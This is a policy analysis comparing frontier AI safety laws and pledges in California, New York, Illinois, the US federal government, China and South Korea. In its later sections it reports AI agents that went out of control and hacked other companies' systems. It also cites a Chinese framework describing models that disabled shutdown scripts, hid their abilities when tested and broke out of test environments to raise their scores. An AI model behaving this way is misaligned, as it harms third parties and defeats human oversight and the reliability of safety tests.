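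Illinois followed with SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. It copies most of California's text but takes the 72-hour deadline from New York and adds an audit requirement. California's act has applied since 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. New York's act and the Illinois incident and whistleblower rules take effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois framework and audit duties begin a year later.

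### The provisions compared

The last column of the table compares the three enacted laws with the 2023 and 2024 pledges, or with SB 1047 where the pledges did not cover the subject. "Large developers" are those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE as passed (June 2025) | RAISE as amended (2026) | SB 315 (Illinois) | Outcome |
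|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Before training | Large developers | Before release | As California, "in detail" | As California, from 2028 | Kept |
| Publication | Redacted | Redacted | Redacted | Redacted | Redacted | Kept |
| Risk assessment | Required before release | Describe approach; publish summaries | Describe tests in detail; keep results | As California | As California | Disclosure duty |
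| Refusing to release a dangerous model | Ban on release | Describe how assessments affect the decision | Ban on release | As California | As California | Disclosure duty |
| Security of model weights | Required before training | Describe practices | Describe "reasonable" protections | As California | As California | Disclosure duty |
| Incident reporting | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Narrowed |
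| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees who manage safety risks | None | None | Employees who manage safety risks | Narrowed; dropped in New York |
| Third-party audit | Every year | None; report whether outsiders took part | None | As California | Every year from 2028 | Disclosure duty; kept in Illinois |
| Shutdown capability | Required | None | None | None | None | Dropped |
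| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Narrowed |
| Covered model | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million; some fine-tuned versions | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million; some smaller copies | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Narrowed |
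| Catastrophic harm | Mass casualties, $500 million in damage, or similarly grave harm | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | As California | As California | Narrowed |

The safety framework is the pledge that most clearly became state law. Some smaller Seoul signatories fall below the revenue threshold, but most frontier companies are well above it. Other promises can also become legally binding if a company includes them in its framework. For example, if a developer's framework says it will not release a model above a certain level of risk, releasing one breaks California law. The Seoul promise to stop is therefore enforceable only against companies that repeat it in their frameworks.

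A million-dollar penalty is less than 0.2% of any large developer's annual revenue, while fines under the EU's AI Act can reach 3% of worldwide turnover. The California Assembly committee described SB 53's penalties as "much more lenient" than those of SB 1047. A court could raise the total by treating repeated breaches as separate violations, but apart from any damage to its reputation, a leading developer would lose very little from a single breach.

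The state laws require companies to report less than they had pledged to share, but reporting is now compulsory and has deadlines. The companies had promised to share information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards, while the laws cover only a short list of serious events. In practice, developers may follow the shortest deadline, since one that must tell New York and Illinois about an incident within 72 hours gains little from waiting 15 days to tell California. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three acts form a de facto national standard, because developers operate in all three states.

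### The audit clause

The outside testing that companies promised in 2023 examines the model itself, whereas an audit checks whether a company has followed its rules. SB 1047 would have required a yearly audit. After the bill was vetoed, legislators in New York, California, Illinois and Michigan put audits into their own bills. Michigan's bill was still far from approval in June 2026, according to CSIS.

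New York's bill of March 2025 would have required a large developer to hire an outside auditor each year, starting when the act took effect or 90 days after the developer first qualified. The auditor would have seen unredacted documents and reported on the developer's compliance, any breaches and its internal controls. The developer would have published a redacted copy of the report and shown the full version to the attorney general on request. CSIS reports that the requirement met fierce opposition. The text that the legislature passed in June no longer included it, so Hochul's amendments did not remove it.

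California's SB 53 initially contained no audit requirement. According to CSIS, legislators added one in July 2025, the month after Newsom's experts had recommended independent evaluation. It would have started in 2030, but the amendments of 5 September removed it and left only a duty to disclose whether and how outsiders took part.

California's disclosure duty is weaker than the 2023 commitment, which promised outside testing. But it matches the Seoul pledge almost exactly, since those signatories promised only to explain how outsiders took part, if at all, and it makes that promise enforceable.

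A second amendment further weakened outside checks. Whistleblower protection had covered contractors, but the legislature limited it to employees, who are protected from retaliation if they report that a company has broken its framework. The Assembly committee pointed out that outside red-teamers and auditors would therefore have no protection under the act.

In 2026, Illinois enacted the first American law to require audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins. Although most of the act follows California's, the audit clause closely resembles the one New York had dropped. Both clauses use the same 90-day rule, require an assessment of the developer's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel", and end with the lead auditor's signature. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that SB 1047 had inspired New York's bill, so the clause may have originated in SB 1047, which Newsom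 vetoed. A clause that fails in one state can still serve as a draft for another, which a count of enacted provisions would miss.

The Illinois General Assembly strengthened the audit clause in some ways. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have worked with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Other changes are more favourable to developers. The auditor reports on whether the company has "substantially complied", the company may forbid the auditor to copy documents or take notes, and the state can ask only for a redacted copy of the report. The audit covers only the section of the act on frameworks, transparency reports and related statements, so it leaves out incident reporting and the treatment of whistleblowers.

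An auditor can confirm that a company did what its framework promised, but a weak framework is easier to follow. A developer could remove demanding promises from its framework before 2028, as Google did with its commitments under the EU's disinformation code in response to upcoming audits. It would have to publish its reasons, which might embarrass it, but Illinois could not refuse the change.

Under all three acts, a developer can in some circumstances comply by following an equivalent federal rule. California and New York require equivalence only on incident reporting, but Illinois also requires the federal rule to include audits at least as strict as its own. A developer therefore cannot avoid Illinois's audit requirement by following a weaker federal rule, though Congress could still pre-empt the state's law altogether.

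### Where nine frameworks agree and disagree

CSIS compared nine texts on frontier AI up to June 2026. Six were state bills: SB 1047, SB 53, RAISE, SB 315 and pending bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The others were the Seoul commitments, the safety chapter of the EU's code and a transparency framework Anthropic proposed to legislators. All nine require or promise a safety framework, some form of publication, and steps to assess and reduce risk. All except Anthropic's proposal also include security measures.

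CSIS treats this agreement as the basis for a possible federal law. The nine texts do agree, but only in general terms. All of them include risk assessment, for example, but the EU's code is much more exact about it than California's act. CSIS acknowledges that the shared measures are the "minimum common denominator" that companies and governments could accept.

The texts differ much more in scope. SB 1047 would have placed duties on operators of large computing clusters as well as developers, while SB 53 covers only developers. The EU's computing threshold is a tenth of the American one, and its AI Office can also designate models below the EU threshold. All the state bills cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes by a model acting largely on its own, and most add loss of control. Only the EU's code adds large-scale manipulation and other societal risks. The American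 definitions omit discrimination, which the 2023 pledge included in red-teaming.

Differences in scope can matter more than differences in method because they decide whether a company has any duties at all. In May 2026, CSIS used estimates from the research group Epoch AI and counted only three models above 10²⁶ operations, made by OpenAI and xAI. The laws probably cover more models than that, because companies often don't disclose how much computing they use, and the acts also count the computing used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the original training run. Anthropic, which had no model on the CSIS list, wrote in its letter supporting SB 53 that the bill would govern systems built by developers like itself.

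CSIS doubts that the agreement on methods came from other governments copying the EU, and points instead to the same people and companies working on several texts. Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then helped lead the drafting of the EU's code, and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford worked on both the code and the report for Newsom. The American computing threshold came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Because of this overlap, matching provisions in two texts often do not show which influenced the other.

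CSIS also found that the strictest state proposals failed, while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law. The Illinois audit is a partial exception, since large developers were not already commissioning the yearly compliance audits it requires. The pattern is strongest for duties that would have overridden a company's own judgment, such as the bans on release. California's ban was in a bill that the governor vetoed, and New York repealed its ban about three months after Hochul signed it.

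The computing threshold will also need revision as training methods change, because smaller models may eventually match the abilities of today's largest. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

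## Why are frontier safety rules still voluntary at US federal level?

Congress has never passed a law on the safety of frontier models, so a president can only use the powers that older statutes grant or ask companies for promises. Those statutes let the government demand information from companies, set conditions on what it buys and restrict exports, but none clearly lets it order a developer to test a model or delay a release. Presidents Biden and Trump have therefore both relied on pledges for most of what they wanted. Biden turned part of the 2023 pledges into a legal duty, but Trump cancelled it and continues to oppose federal legislation.

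### What Biden's order made binding

The White House was already preparing an executive order when it announced the pledges in July 2023, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023). Biden signed Executive Order 14110 that October. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry and collect information about it for national defence.

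Companies developing a model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, who held the model's weights and how the weights were protected, and how the model performed in red-team tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³ operations. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

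The order thus turned two of the 2023 pledges, on testing and on protecting weights, into disclosure duties. It could require a company to report its test results, but it set no minimum amount of testing and no level of risk at which a company had to stop. Companies reported to the government, so their pledge to tell the public what each new model can and cannot do stayed voluntary. The order turned the pledge to mark AI-generated content into a request for Commerce to write guidance.

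In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation to collect the reports every quarter, but it had not finished the rule when Trump took office. Trump revoked the order on his own authority on 20 January 2025, his first day, ending the duty less than 15 months after it began. Three days later, he signed a second order directing officials to review everything the government had done under the revoked one.

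The binding requirements on developers disappeared with Biden's order, but some of what the order produced survived. The Commerce Department had set up an AI Safety Institute, and in 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to new models before release. The Trump administration kept the institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The order also led to the guidance on generative AI that companies in Texas can now cite in their defence, and its 10²⁶ threshold is in the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

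### The order against state AI laws

With no federal duty left, only the states had binding rules on frontier models, and the administration tried to limit those as well. In July 2025 the Senate had already voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a provision meant to stop states from regulating AI for ten years.

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 in December 2025. An executive order cannot override state law by itself, because pre-emption needs an act of Congress or a rule from an agency that Congress has empowered, so the order works indirectly. It created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. It told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome of those laws, and states on the list could lose some federal broadband funding. It asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state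 rules. It also told officials to draft legislation for Congress that would pre-empt state AI laws, except those on child safety, data centres or a state's own use of AI.

Disclosure duties are a particular target. The Commerce Department's list had to include laws that force developers to report information in violation of the First Amendment, which protects companies from some kinds of compelled speech. Most pledges that became state law did so as disclosure duties, so a court that broadly accepted this First Amendment argument would strike down even the mildest binding rules.

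It is hard to predict how courts would treat a law requiring AI companies to disclose their safety practices. American courts generally let governments require companies to state plain facts about their products, but they are stricter when a law makes a company describe its views on a disputed subject. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled against parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation. A list of security practices looks more like plain fact, while a company's account of how it judges catastrophic risk may look more like opinion.

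The threat of lawsuits did not stop New York from finishing its act in March 2026 or Illinois from passing one that summer.

Developers reasonably object to differing state laws, since they release the same model everywhere and cannot easily follow fifty sets of rules. This objection is weaker for frontier safety than for AI in general, because the three state acts are nearly identical. The main risk of pre-emption is that Congress would override the state acts without adopting duties of its own, which would leave developers with no US frontier safety law to follow. Congress could avoid this by setting a minimum that states may exceed, as the federal health privacy rules do.

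### Access by invitation

In the spring of 2026 the administration became more interested in what frontier models could do. Trump cancelled the signing of an AI security order hours before the ceremony, then issued a revised version at the start of June. *Oversight by Invitation* (Loring, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a note from the law firm Jones Walker, describes the revised order as "sixty days lighter". The order invites developers to give the government access to their models before release, but doesn't require them to.

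This extends the arrangement that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted in 2024. Biden's order was almost the reverse, requiring companies to report test results but not to give officials access to their models. Access is more useful than a report because government testers can check for things the company missed or preferred not to look for. But a developer can decline testing when it expects a bad result, which is when testing would matter most.

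The government also had binding powers in this period, and it issued an export control directive in June 2026. Export controls rest on a 2018 statute that lets the Commerce Department require companies to get a licence before sending controlled items abroad, with criminal penalties for wilful breaches. Biden's administration had tried to apply them to the weights of the most advanced closed models in January 2025, using the same 10²⁶ threshold, but Trump's administration withdrew that rule that May. Export controls can keep a model or chip away from a foreign rival, but Congress didn't design them to decide whether a model is safe to release to Americans.

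### The Joint Commitment and its deadlines

Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents had gone out of control and hacked into other companies' systems. In a mid-September poll, 73% of Americans said they worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Midterm elections were due on 3 November.

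On 29 September Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, drafted it. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a conversation Zuckerberg had the week before with House Speaker Mike Johnson. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). The leaders of Microsoft and Amazon came to the White House lunch but did not sign, though both companies had made the 2023 pledges.

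The companies promised to adopt internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, and to give staff enough authority to make sure models do not hack into systems. They also promised to hire an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and to have a committee of each company's board review the reports from internal and external auditors.

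The accord had no dates, but on 3 December the companies agreed on some with the administration's Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates.

| Subject | 2023 pledges | 2026 accord | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal checks | Red-teaming of major new models | Controls that monitor capabilities and alignment; staff with authority to act | Safety team and a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026; minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
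| Outside checks | Independent experts help to test major public releases | External auditor assesses whether the controls work | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing the audit |
| Board oversight | None | Independent committee reviews the auditors' reports | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |
| Public reports on each new model | Yes | Not among the four points | None |
| Protection of model weights | Investment in safeguards | Not among the four points | None |
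| Sharing information on dangerous capabilities | With other companies and governments | Not among the four points | None |

The audit and the board committee are new. The audit could go further than the one in Illinois, which only checks compliance. An auditor who asks whether the controls work could find that a company followed its rules but that the rules were inadequate. However, the accord does not tie the audit to the release of a model, unlike the 2023 pledge on outside testing, which tried to. A company could release several models before its auditor finished the first report.

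The deadlines are also in an odd order. Companies must hire their auditors a month before they must have minimum standards in place, so the auditors may start with nothing to audit against. The auditors could help write the standards, but then they would be checking their own work.

Listed American companies already handle their accounts in much the same way, with internal controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, made much of that structure compulsory. It also created a public body to inspect auditors and made it a crime for executives to knowingly certify false reports. The accord has no inspectors or penalties, and AI auditors have no equivalent of settled accounting rules.

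So a company that misses a date faces no official consequence. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce it. The task force can ask a company for an explanation, but no statute lets it impose a fine. The Federal Trade Commission could in theory treat a broken public promise as deception, as it did with Everalbum. A case over a late auditor would be hard to bring, since the commission would have to show that the promise misled consumers about something that mattered to them. Duball also noticed that Trump left the commission off his list of agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. A developer could give the promises legal force by writing them into the safety framework that California requires, but it doesn't have to.

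### Three proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, compares three major proposals on frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026. Representative Lori Trahan sponsors the FRONTIER Act, which she has revised, and Senator Adam Schiff sponsors the MONITOR Act. The third, the SAFE AI Act, is a discussion draft with one Republican backer. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

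The proposals differ in when the government could step in. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, much as a drug company does before selling a new medicine, so a slow regulator would delay the release. Where a regulator can only block a release, the developer can go ahead unless the regulator acts in time. This difference matters a great deal when an agency is understaffed, as the EU's AI Office already is and a new American regulator might be.

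The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator has the power to block dangerous models but no fixed measure of danger. Governor Hochul's objection to New York's ban applies here too. A regulator could develop a measure through its decisions over time, as courts did with American competition law, but the first developer it blocked would have a good argument that it could not have known the rule. OpenAI was backing the FRONTIER Act by mid-September (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*).

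The SAFE AI draft would place government evaluators inside the companies, whereas under the accord each company chooses and pays its own auditor. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which neither the 2023 pledges nor the state acts attempted. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage, so even if Congress passed the draft in January 2027, they would not apply until the middle of 2028, after the Illinois audits begin.

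The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. At present, people harmed by a model have to rely on older laws. OpenAI faces a class action over the break-in at Hugging Face under a California computer fraud statute, which punishes people who "knowingly" access a system without permission. OpenAI can argue that it did not know what its models were doing, but the draft would make that argument much less useful. Injured people could bring cases under the draft without a regulator, but only after the harm and when somebody can trace it to a model.

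All three bills would set a national minimum and leave stronger state laws in place, the opposite of what the December 2025 order sought. This may lose them support among Republicans and companies that want a single rulebook. Each would also need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. Any bill not enacted before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 would have to be reintroduced.

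### A first step or a substitute?

*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg called the accord "a start" when speaking to reporters, and that its text states "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. There is a decent case for taking this seriously. If the companies keep to their dates, by 2027 there will be firms that audit AI developers, internal standards to compare and boards used to reading the results. Congress would then find it easier to legislate, because it would be writing an existing practice into law, as California did with safety frameworks.

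California had a legislator with a bill and a governor willing to sign it, whereas the accord sets no date for considering a law and assigns nobody to draft one. Johnson told reporters that technological change and a lack of consensus had "rendered obsolete" the principles and legislative solutions in an earlier report by the House's AI task force. The accord began in a conversation between Johnson and the head of a company it covers. As Speaker, Johnson largely controls which bills reach a vote in the House, so he is the person best placed to delay a statute.

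This is partly why critics see the accord as a replacement for law. Duball calls it a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump opposes. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. The critics' view fits the experiments on voluntary environmental programmes, in which modest promises weakened support for strict rules.

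So far there is little sign of that effect here. Congress was already at an impasse before September, so the accord cannot have caused it. All three proposals were still open in December, and they include stronger powers than any state has enacted. Microsoft and Amazon have not joined the accord, and the absence of such large companies should weaken any such effect. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), published in December, calls for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Microsoft may gain from rules that fall hardest on its rivals' models, but the paper makes it harder to argue that industry as a whole prefers to regulate itself.

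Others defend self-regulation as the better tool for frontier AI, whether or not Congress acts. Trump argued that it is very hard for outsiders to "get into these models" because they are so complex. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, said the accord balances regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety research. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the accord a positive step in many ways but said it leaves questions about frontier AI unanswered. A private standard, like other soft law, is also easier to revise than a statute.

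Developers know their models best, and legislators would probably write poor technical tests, so the argument from complexity is a good reason to let experts write the tests. It doesn't explain why companies should face no consequences for failing them. Developers' knowledge also did not prevent the summer's break-ins. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face incident.

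American finance has a model that combines expertise with penalties. In a July 2026 essay, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers. Rubio-Licht reports that the essay prompted talks between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about a body that would test advanced models before release. FINRA can fine brokers or expel them from the business because federal law requires almost all brokers who deal with the public to join, and a public regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. Without a similar statute, a developer expelled from an AI body could keep releasing models.

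## How did China and South Korea turn guidance into binding rules?

In China, unlike the United States, an officially optional technical standard can keep a chatbot off the market, because a chatbot that fails it will not normally get permission to launch. But the standard mainly tests the content a chatbot produces, and China's guidance on severe risks is still voluntary. South Korea put its rules into a single statute, the AI Basic Act, which includes a duty for the most powerful models but only small fines for violating it.

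### China's ethics principles and the rules that followed

In June 2019 an expert committee under China's science ministry published eight principles for governing AI: harmony, fairness, inclusion and sharing, respect for privacy, safety and controllability, shared responsibility, open cooperation and agile governance. The principles carried no penalties, and neither did the more specific ethics norms that the same committee issued in September 2021. Under those norms, people should be able to refuse an AI service, end an interaction with an AI system and stop the system itself at any time.

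The binding rules came from another body, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulated one kind of product at a time, usually jointly with ministries. Since March 2022, companies that use algorithms to recommend content or goods have had to outline how the algorithms work and let users switch off personalised recommendations. They may not use a customer's habits to set unreasonably different prices. Since January 2023, companies that offer tools for editing faces or voices have had to prompt users to get consent from anyone whose face or voice they edit. The Interim Measures on generative AI, which cover chatbots and image generators, took effect in August 2023.

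China's regulators softened the generative AI rules before adopting them. The April 2023 draft would have required companies to guarantee that their training data were truthful, accurate and objective. The final text requires only "effective measures" to improve the data. It also exempts organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, so the rules don't cover a laboratory that builds a powerful model and uses it only internally.

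| Principle in the 2019 and 2021 texts | Binding counterpart | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 | Kept |
| Fairness | Ban on unreasonable price differences; discrimination tests for chatbots | Narrowed |
| Freedom to refuse or leave an AI service | Off switch for personalised recommendations | Narrowed |
| Transparency | Outline of how a recommendation algorithm works; labels on synthetic content | Disclosure duty |
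| Safety and controllability | Security assessment and filing for services open to the public | Narrowed |
| Power to stop any AI system at any time | No general rule | Dropped |
| Sharing the benefits, open cooperation, ethical literacy | None | Dropped |

The resemblance between the ethics texts and the rules does not prove that one came from the other. CAC published its draft rules on recommendation algorithms, including the off switch, in August 2021, a month before the ethics norms appeared. The two bodies were probably responding to the same complaints about shopping and video apps.

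Some principles, such as "open cooperation", had little chance of becoming duties because it is hard to say what a company would have to do to breach them. The power to stop an AI system can become a duty, as it did when the EU turned a similar item on its 2019 checklist into a design requirement for high-risk systems. China has no stop requirement as general, but it has made ethics review compulsory for some research. Since December 2023, universities and companies doing ethically sensitive work on AI have had to set up review committees. Some projects, such as highly autonomous decision systems that could endanger people's safety or health, need a second review by outside experts.

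### How an optional standard binds in practice

The Interim Measures require a security assessment and an algorithm filing from any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Regulators apply these requirements to nearly every chatbot open to the public, but the measures do not specify what a company must do to pass the assessment.

In February 2024, the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), a standards committee that works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), published a technical document on generative AI. *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers political and other illegal content, such as incitement to subvert state power. The second covers nine kinds of discrimination, including those based on ethnicity, sex, age and health.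 The others cover commercial wrongdoing, violations of individual rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

TC260 then set numerical tests. Reviewers must check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. When testers draw 1,000 of them, at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The second set includes questions on China's political system, history and national heroes, so companies cannot pass by making their chatbots avoid all sensitive subjects.

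To file, a company checks its service against the document's requirements clause by clause, or hires an outside firm to do so. It sends the resulting report, its test questions and its list of blocked keywords to the provincial office of the internet regulator, CAC. The provincial office reviews the material and tests the service before passing the case to CAC in Beijing. CAC publishes the names of the services that pass, which numbered 302 by the end of 2024. Apps that only connect to a model already on the list can use a simpler local registration.

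Legally, this filing is a notification rather than a licence, but companies treat it as permission. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only at the end of August, after regulators had cleared it. Chinese experts and industry figures still count model filing and content compliance among their main practical concerns, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, an article in a technology policy newsletter.

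In April 2025 China's standards authorities turned the document into a national standard, GB/T 45654, which took effect that November. The "T" marks it as recommended. *TC260 National AI Standards* (2026), a page by the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions, lists four standards that define compliance for generative AI, and only the one on labelling AI content is mandatory. Becoming a national standard therefore gave the security requirements more status but did not make them compulsory. The filing is compulsory, though, and a reviewer who has the standard available has little reason to accept a different test.

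The Chinese standard is much harder to ignore than the EU's code of practice because it is enforced before launch. Meta, which refused to sign the code, can keep offering its models unless the AI Office acts against it, while a Chinese company that objects to TC260's tests can't launch until it persuades the regulator.

This system turned the fairness principle into a test that companies can fail, which few ethics texts have done. It did much less about severe risks. The 2024 document told companies to pay attention to AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and to the possible use of models to make biological or chemical weapons, but it included no tests for these risks. China's first national standards on AI security, which include GB/T 45654, still focused on current harms rather than emerging frontier risks, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing social enterprise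 Concordia AI.

### Loss of control in TC260's frameworks

TC260 has dealt with severe risks mainly in a separate series of voluntary texts. In September 2024 it released the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)*, which was meant to build consensus among governments, companies and researchers. Along with more ordinary problems, the framework listed the possibility that future AI would acquire resources on its own, copy itself and try to take control from people.

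The second version, of September 2025, gave the subject more prominence. TC260 added a principle on trustworthy application and preventing loss of control, and rules for grading risks by severity. It warned that AI may "pose risks of competing with humanity for control". *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) cites this phrase as evidence that China goes further on this point than the EU or California. The wording does go further, but the European and Californian texts are law and the framework is not. SESEC (2025), a project that monitors Chinese standards on behalf of European standards bodies, expected the framework to be the main guide for TC260's later work on AI safety.

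The third version followed on 14 September 2026. CAC guided the work, and the drafters included a research academy and one of CAC's own centres, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a notice on the state news agency's website, 新华网. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats loss of control partly as something that has already begun. It describes models that disabled shutdown scripts to continue a task, hid their abilities once they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. The last case closely matches the break-in by OpenAI's models in July. TC260 concludes that such behaviour could make safety tests unreliable and let models evade human intervention.

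The framework calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control, but it creates none of these itself. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, explains in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that the framework is not mandatory but regulators may use it as a benchmark when they supervise AI products. This is a real possibility because TC260's chatbot requirements gained their force in much the same way.

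Chinese regulators cannot yet require companies to pass some AI safety tests because the tests do not exist. An official involved in the framework told state television that it combines companies' self-assessment, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), on the website of China's national radio. In the same report, an official at CAC's data and technology centre acknowledged that China urgently needs routine professional testing for poisoned training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safeguards.

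In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Zhipu, signed safety commitments organised by China's AI Industry Alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, red-team their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models and support research on frontier safety. Unlike the signatories of the Seoul commitments, they did not promise to set limits beyond which they would stop. The filing system requires testing only for the 31 listed risks. No Chinese rule requires a developer to publish a safety framework or to test for dangerous capabilities before training or releasing a model.

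None of the loss-of-control provisions has become binding. China has come closest with an amendment to its Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, that calls for better monitoring and assessment of AI risks. The newsletter AI Safety in China notes that the amendment addresses the state and creates no new duties for developers. It also found that TC260's guidelines on emergencies involving generative AI barely mention frontier risks.

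Chinese officials differ on how urgent the risk of losing control of AI is. President Xi Jinping referred publicly to "loss of control" at the World AI Conference in July 2026, apparently for the first time, though a contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* doubts that this shows concern about alignment as Western researchers use the word. A major state-affiliated think tank had earlier ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term, according to AI Safety in China. CAC could still make the guidance binding without waiting for the legislature. Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) reports that TC260's working group on AI safety discussed 16 proposed national standards in May 2026. If any of them contains a test for dangerous capabilities, CAC could add that test to the filing.

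### South Korea's one statute

South Korea's science ministry published national AI ethics standards in December 2020. They contain three principles (human dignity, the public good, and the use of technology for its proper purpose) and ten requirements, including transparency, safety, accountability, privacy, data management and a ban on using AI to harm people. The ministry presented the standards as voluntary. The Korean companies Naver and Samsung also signed the Seoul commitments.

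South Korea's National Assembly merged 19 bills into the AI Basic Act and passed it in December 2024. The act took effect on 22 January 2026. As in the EU, the heaviest ordinary duties depend on how a system is used. "High-impact" AI means systems that could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in listed fields such as health care, energy, hiring, lending and transport. Companies that provide these systems must have plans for managing risk, explaining results and protecting users. A person must supervise the system, and the company must keep records of the steps it has taken.

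| Earlier guidance | In the AI Basic Act | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency (2020) | Advance notice to users of generative and high-impact AI; labels on generated content | Narrowed |
| Safety and accountability (2020) | Risk management, human supervision and records for high-impact AI | Narrowed |
| Data management (2020) | Outline of the training data for high-impact AI, where technically feasible | Disclosure duty |
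| Respect for human rights (2020) | Companies should "endeavour" to assess a high-impact system's effects on basic rights | Moved to non-binding text |
| Public good and solidarity (2020) | The government may publish voluntary ethics principles | Moved to non-binding text |
| No use of AI to harm people (2020) | No list of banned uses | Dropped |
| Assess and reduce severe risks (Seoul) | Required above a computing threshold | Narrowed |
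| Publish a safety framework (Seoul) | Report to the ministry, with no duty to publish | Disclosure duty |
| Stop if a risk cannot be kept within limits (Seoul) | None | Dropped |

Privacy is not in the table because South Korea had a strong data protection law before it had AI ethics standards. The duty to "endeavour" to carry out the assessment is in an article of the act, but it has about as much force as an EU recital, because no regulator can fine a company for not trying hard enough. The duty does come with one practical incentive, since public bodies that buy high-impact AI must give preference to products whose makers have carried out the assessment.

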